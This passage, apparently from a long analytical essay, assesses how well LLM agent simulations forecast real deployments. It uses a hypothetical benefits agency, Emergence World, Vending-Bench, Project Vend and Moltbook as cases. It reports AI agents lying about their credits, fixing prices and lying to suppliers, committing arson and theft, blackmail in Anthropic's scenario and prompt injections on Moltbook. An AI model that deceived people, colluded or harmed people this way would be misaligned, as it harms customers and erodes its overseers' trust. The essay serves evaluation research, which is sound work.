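None of this shows which rulings were right, because the game has no correct answers and no human experts judged the same actions. The rules were perfectly consistent, but they set the average chance of success at 74.3%, while players put it at 58.5%. The target formula alone reproduces the player's stated chance, so the extra 16 points must have come from the modifiers. A semi-rigid judge starts from these higher chances, whether or not they are justified.

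The experiment also covers only one scenario. Because the players followed a script, it measures the effect of changed rulings on a fixed series of actions. In a live game, one changed ruling could lead players to choose different actions for the rest of the game. Epstein runs a consultancy that designs wargames and could profit if more people adopted these methods.

### Who decides the agency's appeals?

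The benefits agency's forecast of 240 uncorrected wrongful refusals per 10,000 claims assumed that half of all appeals succeed. The designers chose that success rate rather than deriving it from the agents' behaviour.

Suppose the agency's human caseworkers currently leave 250 wrongful refusals uncorrected per 10,000 claims. If a share a of appeals succeeds, the AI office leaves

300 × (1 − 0.4a).

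This is below 250 only if a is above about 42%. If a is 50%, as the designers assume, the AI office leaves 240 and looks better than the present one. If a is 35%, it leaves 258 and looks worse. The AI agents behave identically in both cases, so which system the agency will prefer depends on the designers' assumption about appeals.

The effect is larger if applicants hear how other people's appeals went. Say that the share who appeal is 0.8a, which still gives 40% when half of appeals succeed. The number of uncorrected refusals becomes

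300 × (1 − 0.8a²).

As the success rate of appeals rises from 35% to 65%, the forecast now falls from 271 to 199. Without this feedback it would fall only from 258 to 222, so the same uncertainty about appeals now changes the forecast by twice as much.

The agency could replace the percentage with a language model that reads each appeal, but the model's judgement would also be an assumption, and a less visible one. Of the 300 people wrongly refused, 120 appeal. If the model were as inconsistent as Epstein's free judges, about 19 of those appeals would end differently on a second run. The total number of successful appeals might hardly change, but if the agency wanted to know whether applicants with irregular incomes lose more appeals than others, the answer might depend on a dozen decisions.

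### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy for a fixed rule is to vary it. The agency can calculate the forecast for every plausible success rate and report that its preference changes at 42%. This gives decision-makers a range, when they may want a single number. Records of past appeals could narrow the range, although appeals against AI decisions may go differently.

If a model decides the appeals, the agency can give it written rules and require it to explain every departure from them. Staff have to write the rules, and the rules may exclude the unexpected kind of appeal that the simulation was supposed to reveal. Downes-Martin warned, in a passage that Epstein quotes, that methods which assume we already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". The agency could therefore let the model judge freely in early runs, when the agency is looking for surprises, and hold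 it to the rules when comparing arrangements.

Having the model judge the logged appeals a second time requires only computing. Epstein's repeat runs took 2,213 model calls. A second run exposes inconsistent judgments, but not mistakes the model makes every time. A panel of four models takes about four times as much computing as a single judge and makes the result less dependent on any one model. Removing one member of Epstein's panel changed only 3.8% of results on average. But all four models may make the same mistake about how appeals work.

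Weuve and colleagues recommend that umpires record the main assumptions behind their rulings. A program can do this very easily, but somebody has to read the records. A model's stated reason also may not be what caused its decision.

The agency needs people to check whether the rulings are realistic. Epstein plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings. The agency could ask its appeals officers to do the same with 40 simulated appeals, which might take them several days. If they agreed with the model on 32, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. A sample of 40 is therefore enough to detect a very poor judge, but confirming that the model is a good one would take more appeals.

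The agency should also consider who writes the rules. Rubel argues that sponsors rarely hear unwelcome results from their own games, and wants someone without a stake to sponsor the game or at least analyse it. By the same reasoning, the company that sells the AI agents should not choose the success rate for appeals. An independent analyst would need time to learn how the agency works, and enough protection to report that the 42% threshold is higher than the success rate in the agency's records.

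## What repeated runs add

A wargame that occupies fifty officers for a week usually takes place only once, so nobody can tell whether its result was typical. Simulations with language models appear to solve this problem. The benefits agency could run its simulated office 1,000 times over a weekend and report that wrongful refusals spread from agent to agent in 620 of the runs.

Rubel concedes that repetition would help. He describes a board game at the Naval War College in which a small fleet crushed a larger one because its player rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. A player on the losing side complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Rubel writes that the most frequent outcomes over a hundred or a thousand games would put such a fluke in perspective. But he also objects to some uses of counts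 and dice, and his objections apply to language models too.

### What a count of runs measures

A large military organisation once built a system that combined lessons from many games and gave more weight to results that appeared more often. Rubel thought the idea had potential but the execution was poor. The system mostly processed senior experts' comments rather than what had happened in the games. Organisers also tended to invite the same experts, so one person with a firm opinion could make a finding look well supported by repeating it at every game.

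A simulation avoids the first fault because its log records actions. The second is harder to avoid, since 1,000 runs on one model are like consulting the same expert 1,000 times. Suppose the model accepts any case note that sounds official. Refusals will then spread in most runs, and the runs will agree because of this one tendency. That agreement is useful to an agency that will deploy the same model, but it is not evidence about human caseworkers if the agents are standing in for them.

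Rubel thinks it goes too far to say that a die simulates whatever a game's designer left out. For example, a designer may give a missile an 80% chance of hitting a ship although the missile's machinery works 99% of the time. The 19-point difference stands for things like operator error and clever manoeuvres by the target. Rubel does accept dice for processes that really are random, such as some kinds of radar detection.

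Runs of a simulated society differ largely because the harness draws each piece of text at random. A deployed agent's harness does the same, so this randomness is realistic for agents that play themselves, but not for simulated applicants. If a simulated applicant appeals in 7 runs out of 10, the 70% comes from the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, whereas real applicants differ in savings, health and patience. Designers can even change the figure with a setting called temperature, which controls how random the draws are. Lowering the temperature makes the runs agree more but adds no information about applicants.

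### How much a thousand runs are worth

Runs of the same design differ by chance. For example, a model that judges appeals may rule differently the second time. Averaging over more runs reduces the uncertainty this causes. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from choices all the runs share, such as the model, the wording of the prompts and the invented claim files, because every new run repeats those choices and any error they cause.

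To see how much this matters, write the result of a run as

result = m + d + e,

where m is the average over all the designs that a reasonable person might have chosen, d is the error of the chosen design, and e is chance. The design error d is the same in every run, while e is new each time. Let D and E be their variances, and let r = D / (D + E), the share of the total variance that comes from shared choices. The average of n runs then has variance D + E/n. If every run had a fresh design, the variance would be (D + E)/n. The effective number of runs is the number of fresh-design runs that would be as precise as the n actual ones:

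(D + E) / (D + E/n) = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Actual runs | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If shared choices account for only a tenth of the variance, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 10 independent runs. A million runs would give little more, because the effective number of runs can never exceed 1/r, where r is the fraction of variance due to shared choices.

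The agency would learn much more by spreading the same runs over several designs. With 20 independently chosen designs and 50 runs of each, the effective number is

20 × 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 169.

This measures how precise the estimate of m, the average over designs, is. That average can still be far from the truth if all the designs share a fault.

### When bullet points change the result

Shared choices can account for far more than a tenth of the variance. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, varied the format of part of a prompt, a detail that most designers would consider trivial. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and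 the other earns nothing. The prompt described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

Replacing the paragraph with bullets lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for DeepSeek v3.2. A designer who had checked the layout only on DeepSeek would have concluded that it didn't matter.

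*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study published by the same team in October, found that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph layout and 23.0% with the bullet layout. DeepSeek's largest difference between any two layouts was 7.7 points. The published confidence interval for GPT-5.2 implies that r is roughly 0.7 if these two layouts are the only options and 0.8 if they are a sample of many. At either value, thirty runs with one layout provide less information than two independent runs. A typical pair of layouts would give a lower r, because this pair differed the most.

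Much of the effect came from interaction between the agents. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs with fixed strategies, the layout changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. With DeepSeek, interaction made the effect smaller. Testing one agent alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how sensitive a group will be to the layout.

Both papers also simulate 100 users of a social network who argue about AI regulation, and measure how strongly users cluster with others who share their view. In the October study, the layout of the users' descriptions changed this measure by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 and 0.002 for Claude Haiku, on a scale from −1 to 1. The papers' results differ on which other settings matter. In May, showing GPT-5.2's users more posts strengthened the clustering, and changing how often users were active had no significant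 effect. In October, activity had a significant effect and the number of posts did not. The later study compared matched pairs of runs, which may explain part of the reversal, but one audit is evidently not enough to show which choices are safe to ignore.

The agency can avoid the layout problem for its own AI agents by copying the real role prompt exactly, including the bullet points. The prompts for simulated applicants have no correct layout to copy, so the agency should try several layouts and report the range of results.

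### A thousand clean runs

Suppose the agency simulates its office 1,000 times and a certain failure never appears. By the formula that applied to the 440 clean runs in the shared computing environment, a failure that occurs in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that the failure occurs in fewer than 0.3% of simulated runs.

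The bound does not carry over to the real office. Treat each run as one claim, and let w be the share of real claims with some feature that no simulated claim has. If the failure rate is f for those claims and p for the rest, the real rate is

(1 − w) × p + w × f.

The 1,000 runs without a wrongful refusal limit p, but not w or f. If 4% of real applicants have changed their surname between one document and the next, and the agents wrongly refuse half of them, the real rate of wrongful refusals is at least 2%, or 200 per 10,000 claims.

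Varying the design also helps. A failure might be common under one in ten reasonable designs and absent from the rest. A thousand clean runs of a single design would be hardly better evidence against such a failure than a handful. But even with such a failure, the chance that 30 varied designs would all run clean is only about 4% (0.9³⁰).

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Emergence World, a simulated town built by Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI, shows how little readers can infer without knowing how the runs varied. The company ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of the towns, all the agents ran on a single model, a different one in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models.

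About 30 of the tools, such as those for walking, messaging and keeping a diary, are always available. About 40 more appear when they seem relevant, and up to 50 are available only in certain circumstances. For example, an agent can vote only in the town hall, where proposals need 70% support. Agents can also punch one another, steal and set buildings on fire.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and earn more mainly by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant.

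In a post on the company's website, Akkil and colleagues give the number of crimes in each town.

| Model | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days |
| All four mixed | 352 | 3 |

The totals are misleading as a ranking because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed about 46 crimes a day, and so did Grok's until they died out. GPT-5-mini's agents were nearly harmless but failed to do what they needed to survive. Claude's agents committed no crimes but lied the most. A check against the credit records confirmed 18 cases in Claude's town of an agent falsely claiming to have no credits, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's.

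Even the counts are uncertain. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, but the reported total is 352. The breakdown lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, but the text gives 56. Akkil and colleagues do not explain the differences.

They ran each town "several times" but do not say how many, and they report only one run of each. They write that the exact numbers varied but the general character of each town stayed the same. Without the other runs, readers cannot estimate how much the results vary by chance. The ten agents in a town cannot substitute for repeated runs, because they affect one another and so are not independent trials.

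The prompts also encourage conflict. Agents need influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to get it, though it also says violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" has the job of manufacturing "productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The arson tool's description reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". These texts may explain much of the crime, but they cannot explain why Gemini and Claude differed, because all five towns used them.

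This evidence is strong enough to show that agents on these models can steal and commit arson in a town that offers the tools. It also shows that agents that commit no crimes when they live only with agents on the same model can commit some when the models are mixed. The evidence is weaker that Claude's agents commit fewer crimes than Gemini's in this town. The gap is very large and reportedly recurred, but it comes from one set of prompts, and Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models. The study doesn't support any claim about crime rates elsewhere.

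Akkil and colleagues claim that agents absorb the norms of those around them, which they call normative drift. An agent named Kade, running on Claude, committed no crimes in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. That looks at least as much like retaliation as like a new norm. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town and in 0.4% in the mixed town. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and none of them was the conflict mediator, a role that a Grok agent held in the all-Grok town. A better test would be to restart the mixed town from a point before the fires, with and without Flora's arson tool.

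Akkil and colleagues make a serious case that their town is more realistic than ordinary tests. Real agents will work for weeks, so small biases can build up through their memories and other agents' reactions. They will also meet agents from other companies and have to respond to events that no experimenter wrote, which the town imitates with live weather and news. Hour-long tests cannot show any of this. The argument justifies long runs and mixed populations, but some of the choices the town offers are unrealistic. For example, its agents have a tool for arson, which few offices would give their staff. Live news also makes causes harder to isolate, as Akkil and colleagues acknowledge, though experimenters can switch it off.

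They also suggest that the first week may be enough to predict how a town will end, though two of the five towns had already died out by then, so their outcome was known.

### Adding one sentence

Repeated runs are most useful when the experimenter changes a suspected cause between them. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, developed a method for this called RePair. They first adjust a simulation until the behaviour they are studying can occur and the outcome has room to rise or fall. They then write the suspected cause as one sentence, predict its effect, and add the sentence to every agent's description. They pair each run that includes the sentence with one that omits it, using the same model and background text. Finally, they check the logs to see whether the agents did what the explanation requires.

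One of the four simulations copies a famous experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Four players receive 20 credits each period and may put some into a shared project. Each contributed credit pays 0.4 credits to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. Players can then pay to punish one another. When people played, contributions stayed high if punishment was possible and fell over time if it wasn't. Fehr and Gächter's explanation is that people will pay to punish those who take advantage of them.

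When Liu and colleagues gave the agents sentences such as "You are willing to spend to make a point, even when it costs you," punishments rose by 15.6 per run, from a baseline of 6.7. Despite the extra punishment, the share of decisions in which agents contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points, though the average contribution rose by about 1.5 credits.

The timing of an effect can also rule out an explanation for it. In another simulation, agents told that they tend to copy the people around them contributed more, as predicted. But the increase appeared in the first period, before they had seen anyone else's contributions, so copying cannot explain it.

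Across the four simulations, 12 of the 23 sentences had clear effects in the predicted direction. For some sentences, the effect depended heavily on wording or position. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking having less than others, and half of them pushed contributions in the opposite direction from the prediction. Moving a sentence about matching other people's contributions from the end of the description to near the beginning reduced its effect by about two thirds. Someone who tested only one wording in one position could have repeated the experiment thousands of times and still confidently reached the wrong conclusion.

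The method shows how agents behave when they receive an instruction, but not whether they would behave that way without one. The agency's version of the test deletes a false sentence from a case note and lets the next agent decide again. This avoids the problem because real agents would read such notes too.

### Asking a model directly

The agency could skip the simulation, give a model the plan and the current statistics, and ask it what will happen. This has become a demanding baseline. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. As a team, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 in spring 2025. To justify the months it takes to build, a simulation should therefore be more accurate than a direct forecast, which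 takes minutes.

The studies of Emergence World, prompt layout and RePair do not make that comparison. The nearest evidence is Green and Armstrong's finding, with human participants, that acting out a conflict predicts its outcome better than thinking through the roles.

The simulations by Liu and colleagues can be roughly checked in two cases where the human result is known. People kept contributing when they could punish one another, while the simulated players contributed less and less often. Human discussion groups moved towards more extreme opinions, while the simulated groups stayed close to where they started. Anyone who knew the original studies would have predicted the human results better than these simulations did. However, this check is biased against simulation, because a model asked directly could recall the published results, and it couldn't do that for the agency's plan, which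 has no published results.

A simulation is most likely to improve on a direct forecast when the outcome depends on interaction, as it did when groups of nine agents divided eight jobs among themselves. Simulation also has an advantage when agents play themselves, because it samples their behaviour instead of relying on another model's prediction. For applicants, a direct forecast may well be better, because the model can draw on what happened when other agencies changed their procedures.

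The agency can measure what its simulation adds. Before a pilot, it could write 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 2% of claims will still be undecided after 30 days. It would use a model to estimate the probability of a yes to each question, first from the plan alone and then from the plan and the simulation's results. After the pilot, the agency would score every forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

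Suppose the model raises its probability of undecided claims from 20% to 50% after reading about the simulated claims that stalled. Its score improves from 0.64 to 0.25 if the problem occurs and worsens from 0.04 to 0.25 if it doesn't. An average over 40 questions would begin to show whether the simulation had improved the forecasts, but all 40 would come from the same pilot and share whatever was unusual about it.

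## Simulations compared with real deployments

The benefits agency would learn how far to trust its simulation by scoring the simulation's forecasts against a pilot. Hardly anyone has run such a test on a simulated society. OpenAI scored its forecasts of single responses, but most simulated towns and offices have no real counterpart. Where one exists, the comparison is fair only if the simulation was run before the deployment, produced a forecast specific enough to be wrong, and resembled the deployment in the respects that matter to that forecast. "Agents will make mistakes" is too vague because no deployment could prove it wrong.

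### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers on the web, orders by email, sets prices and tells a helper agent to fill the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock at the end.

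GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies, but the customers were only an equation. For each product, GPT-4o chose a normal price, a normal number of daily sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. In simplified form,

sales = normal sales × (1 + elasticity × price change) × adjustments,

where the price change is a fraction of the normal price, and the adjustments cover the weekday, month, weather and range of products. The program then added random noise. If a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, a price of $2.50 cuts sales to 10 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.25), or about 6 cans.

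Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But only three of the five runs made money, and every model failed in some runs. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It failed to stock the machine and announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee was still charged to its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

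Soon afterwards, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Backlund says they used almost exactly the same code and replaced the simulated parts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Staff could message it on Slack, and Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

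The shop lost money. Three of the five simulated runs were profitable, which suggests a 60% chance of profit if we read the simulation as a forecast. But with so few runs, the 95% interval goes from about 15% to 95%, and the published runs didn't include Sonnet 3.7. Either a profit or a loss would have been consistent with the simulation, so the kinds of failure are more informative than whether the shop made money.

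| Failure | Simulated machine | Real shop, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of deliveries and stock | Yes | No, it reordered when stock ran low |
| Business activity fading until sales stop | Yes, for every model on average | No, but the phase was short |
| Acting on a dramatic false belief | Tried to contact the FBI about a routine fee | Claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and emailed security |
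| Giving discounts to anyone who asks | Impossible | Yes |
| Sending customers to an invented payment account | Impossible | Yes |

In both episodes, the agent encountered a fact that contradicted its account of events and turned to the authorities. Nobody could have predicted the blue blazer in the shop from the FBI email in the simulation. But the simulation did support the broader claim that an agent left running for weeks can act on a false belief, and events in the shop confirmed that claim.

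### What the equation could not ask for

The last two rows of the table have the same cause. The simulation represented customers with an equation, which could not send messages. The founders had expected Claudius to study sales figures and choose snacks. They hadn't planned for custom orders, but staff began placing them. One employee asked for a tungsten cube, others also wanted metal objects, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. A large purchase of cubes caused the steepest loss of the phase.

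When an employee pointed out that almost all the customers qualified for the Anthropic staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. The simulated shopkeepers had similar training, but their customers were represented by an equation, so the simulation did not test how they would respond to such requests.

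Other deployments had the same weakness. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with more than 500 users, none of which had made a meaningful profit. One agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each to people who had copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile, but no order went out because a person still had to approve purchases.

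These customers were not typical either. The machines stood in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where staff usually tried to trick the agents several times a day. Andon Labs acknowledges that this may make the deployments less realistic. A simulation with too few such attempts to match these offices might be better at forecasting how a machine would do in a hospital corridor.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and additional shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds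 tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Andon Labs then made the simulation more realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds, and draws on lessons from real deployments. Its designers had already seen what went wrong in the earlier shops, so those shops can no longer be used to test it.

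### Agents talking through the night

The clearest successful forecast from an earlier experiment concerned how agents talk to each other. The safety report Anthropic published with the Claude 4 models described how long conversations between copies of Claude drifted towards spiritual themes. The shop later ran Claudius and Cash on models from the same generation, and staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had been exchanging messages all night about "eternal transcendence".

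The experiment preceded the deployment, described a specific behaviour and closely resembled the deployment. The models were related, and most of what each agent read overnight came from the other. Anthropic connected the two only afterwards, in a footnote, but the description was already on record and the shop's results could have contradicted it. The case supports a claim about what can happen, but not about how often it happens. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the conversations.

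Another simulation matched a real deployment but came too late to count as a forecast. Backlund describes Cash telling Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message only after placing the order. The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' simulated group orders later made the same mistake, and that simulation helps to explain the shop's failure.

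### A café and a store

In 2026 Andon Labs moved to larger businesses. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona, an agent running a café in Stockholm, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

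Backlund and Petersson had reported forgotten orders among the failures in their 2025 simulation, so it correctly identified a problem that could occur in a real deployment. The cause is less certain. Their paper found no clear link between breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up, but by 2026 Backlund remembered overfilled context windows as almost the main lesson of the first simulation. People's memory of a result can shift towards what happened later, which is one reason to record forecasts in writing.

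The simulation was a poor guide to income. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a conference talk, showed the best models making steady profits in the simulated business. The real café lost about $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. A San Francisco store run by Claude took in $17,194 from 512 sales between March and June and spent $15,744, or 92% of that revenue, on computing for the model. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases at the café on most days.

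The original simulation gave every product a normal level of sales and excluded the cost of running the model from the score. A café also has rent, staff and food that spoils. The simulation was not presented as a model of a café, so it would be the reader's mistake to treat its profits as a forecast for agent-run businesses in general.

Some of the simulation's warnings remain untested. In a version with several competing machines, agents fixed prices together and lied to suppliers about rival offers. Petersson expects such behaviour in the real world too. The café and the store have not faced agent-run competitors like these, so price-fixing between agents could not have appeared there. In the simulation, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated, which is a reason to expect it to treat real customers somewhat better.

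### Moltbook, a society with hidden members

Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to found a religion about crustaceans, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Many people took this as evidence that agents left together build their own institutions.

Simulated societies had encouraged that expectation. In the 2023 town, characters passed on a party invitation, and some turned up on time. Moltbook seemed to show the same thing at a far larger scale, but its conversations were much shallower. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined two weeks of activity by 55,932 agents and found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Agents that seemed to act on their own reciprocated one another's comments 23 times less often than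 people do on social networks.

The difference may come from the environment. Characters in the town kept meeting in the same few places, and the harness reminded them of past encounters. A Moltbook agent typically ran at intervals of four hours or more, when it read a feed and perhaps posted something, so it had little chance to build a relationship.

Unlike the town, Moltbook also had attackers. Li cites work by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content. A prompt injection is text written to make any agent that reads it follow a stranger's commands. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. A security flaw let people post under any agent's name.

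To find out how much of the activity came from people, Li used the agents' timetable. An agent that wakes on schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval.

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation of about 0.2, while several posts within minutes followed by half a day of silence give a value above 1. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and agents above 1 as influenced by people (54.8%). The remaining 29.9% were unclear. Li then traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed the platform's own suggestions, and one was mixed.

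A 44-hour shutdown made it possible to check whether irregular timing was a sign of an owner's involvement. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than among agents in general.

This is good evidence that timing is related to human involvement, but it does not make the measure reliable for a single agent. Only 9,838 agents, or 18% of the total, had posted often enough to classify. A person can write a manifesto and schedule it for the agent's usual hour, and an agent can post irregularly because its server fails. The shutdown could also distort the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, apart from one 48-hour gap in 20 intervals, scores more than 1.5 and would count as human-influenced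 unless the calculation left out the gap. Promotional wording and the owners' Twitter profiles showed no significant association with timing, so the shutdown is the main support for the method.

The religion and the manifestos are therefore poor evidence that simulated societies had been right. The shallow conversations don't prove them wrong either, because the town wasn't presented as a model of a public forum. Moltbook did show that the town simulation left out the owners of real agents, who may be joking, advertising or committing fraud through them.

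### Hits and resemblances

A simulation scores a hit when it supports a statement, made before the event, that the event could have contradicted. A resemblance that people notice afterwards is much easier to find. Suppose a simulation's log contains 30 odd behaviours, and each has a 5% chance of looking similar to some later incident. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is

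1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Someone who searches the log after the incident will usually find a "warning".

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario resembled the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in by AI agents, the incident behind Epstein's game, but did not predict it. Although the scenario showed agents harming people to reach a goal, it contained no break-in and would have matched equally well if the agents had lied to a customer. Anthropic's own exercises clearly failed to predict Claude's break-ins during misconfigured tests.

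The San Francisco store is a better match. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the store's agent, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. In the 2025 simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its notes and never retrieved them. That result supports the claim that an agent can write down information it needs and then fail to use it, and Luna's case confirms it. The simulation had no employees, so it did not indicate that this kind of failure might affect someone's job.

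Another incident had no precursor in the vending simulations. At a listener's request, an Andon Labs radio station run by Gemini played a song that the German army had marched to under the Nazis. The designers of a simulated vending machine had no reason to include such a request. Petersson says real incidents have an "N=1 problem" because they show that something can happen, but nobody can rerun the world to see how often it does.

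### Customers and laws that the simulation lacked

Even a good simulation becomes outdated as people learn how to deal with the agents. Anthropic's staff began by begging Claudius for discounts, tired of that and moved on to other tricks, and eventually tried to fool it less often. The shop's results therefore improved partly because customers got bored and partly because the agent got better. Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls. Results from customers who had lost interest did not predict well what newcomers would do.

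The benefits agency should expect adaptation in the other direction, at least at first, because advisers will learn which wording the agents accept and pass it on to applicants. A simulation in which applicants never change their behavior therefore describes, at best, the first weeks of the deployment.

Institutions also operate under laws and have staff who know them. An Anthropic engineer asked the shop to agree on a price for a large delivery of onions the following January. Both agents were ready to accept until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a security officer job at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. The net effect of laws and staff is hard to guess in advance, because the law created ways to fail that the simulation did not contain and the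 staff prevented failures that a simulated shop without staff would have carried through.

Incentives matter in the same way. Caseworkers may approve an agent's refusals quickly if their manager counts closed files, but they will read the refusals more carefully if they have to defend them in court. A simulation includes neither incentive unless its designers add it.

### When a warning changes the result

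Suppose the agency's simulation forecasts that 4% of claims will stall when documents arrive in batches. The agency adds a reminder that prompts the responsible agent after two weeks, and in the real office only 0.5% of claims stall. The agency cannot tell from its records whether the forecast was right and the reminder prevented most of the stalls, or the forecast was eight times too high and the reminder did nothing.

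Comparing only the forecast of 4% with the observed 0.5% would give the simulation a worse score because people acted on its warning. It would also favour simulations whose warnings people ignore, since only those deployments go ahead unchanged. But if the designers can explain every failed forecast by saying that someone must have acted on it, no result could count as evidence against the simulation.

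These deployments don't show what would have happened otherwise. When Andon Labs asked the café's agent, GPT-5.5, to justify the opening hours, it replied that there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. Project Vend added new models, tools, prompts and a chief executive during the same few months, so Anthropic can show that the shop improved, but not how much each change contributed.

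A partial rollout can recover some of what is missing. The agency could take 2,000 real claims and add the reminder to a random half. If 36 of the 1,000 claims without the reminder stall, the rate is 3.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.4% to 4.8%, so the forecast of 4% was good. If only 5 of the 1,000 claims with the reminder stall, it prevents about 86% of stalled claims. To protect applicants, a caseworker could settle every claim still open after 30 days, once the agency has counted it.

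Caseworkers who know of the warning about stalled claims may watch for them in both halves, which would weaken the comparison by making the forecast look too high and the reminder less useful than it is. The agency could assign whole districts to one arrangement or the other, but comparing a few districts is much less precise than comparing 2,000 separate claims. A small rollout also cannot show effects that depend on scale, such as advisers across the country learning the agents' habits.

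If the simulation's warning leads the agency to abandon the whole plan, there will be no real rate to compare with the forecast. Outsiders could then judge the simulation only by its other forecasts, such as how the human caseworkers would perform in the same year.

### From the simulation to a limited deployment

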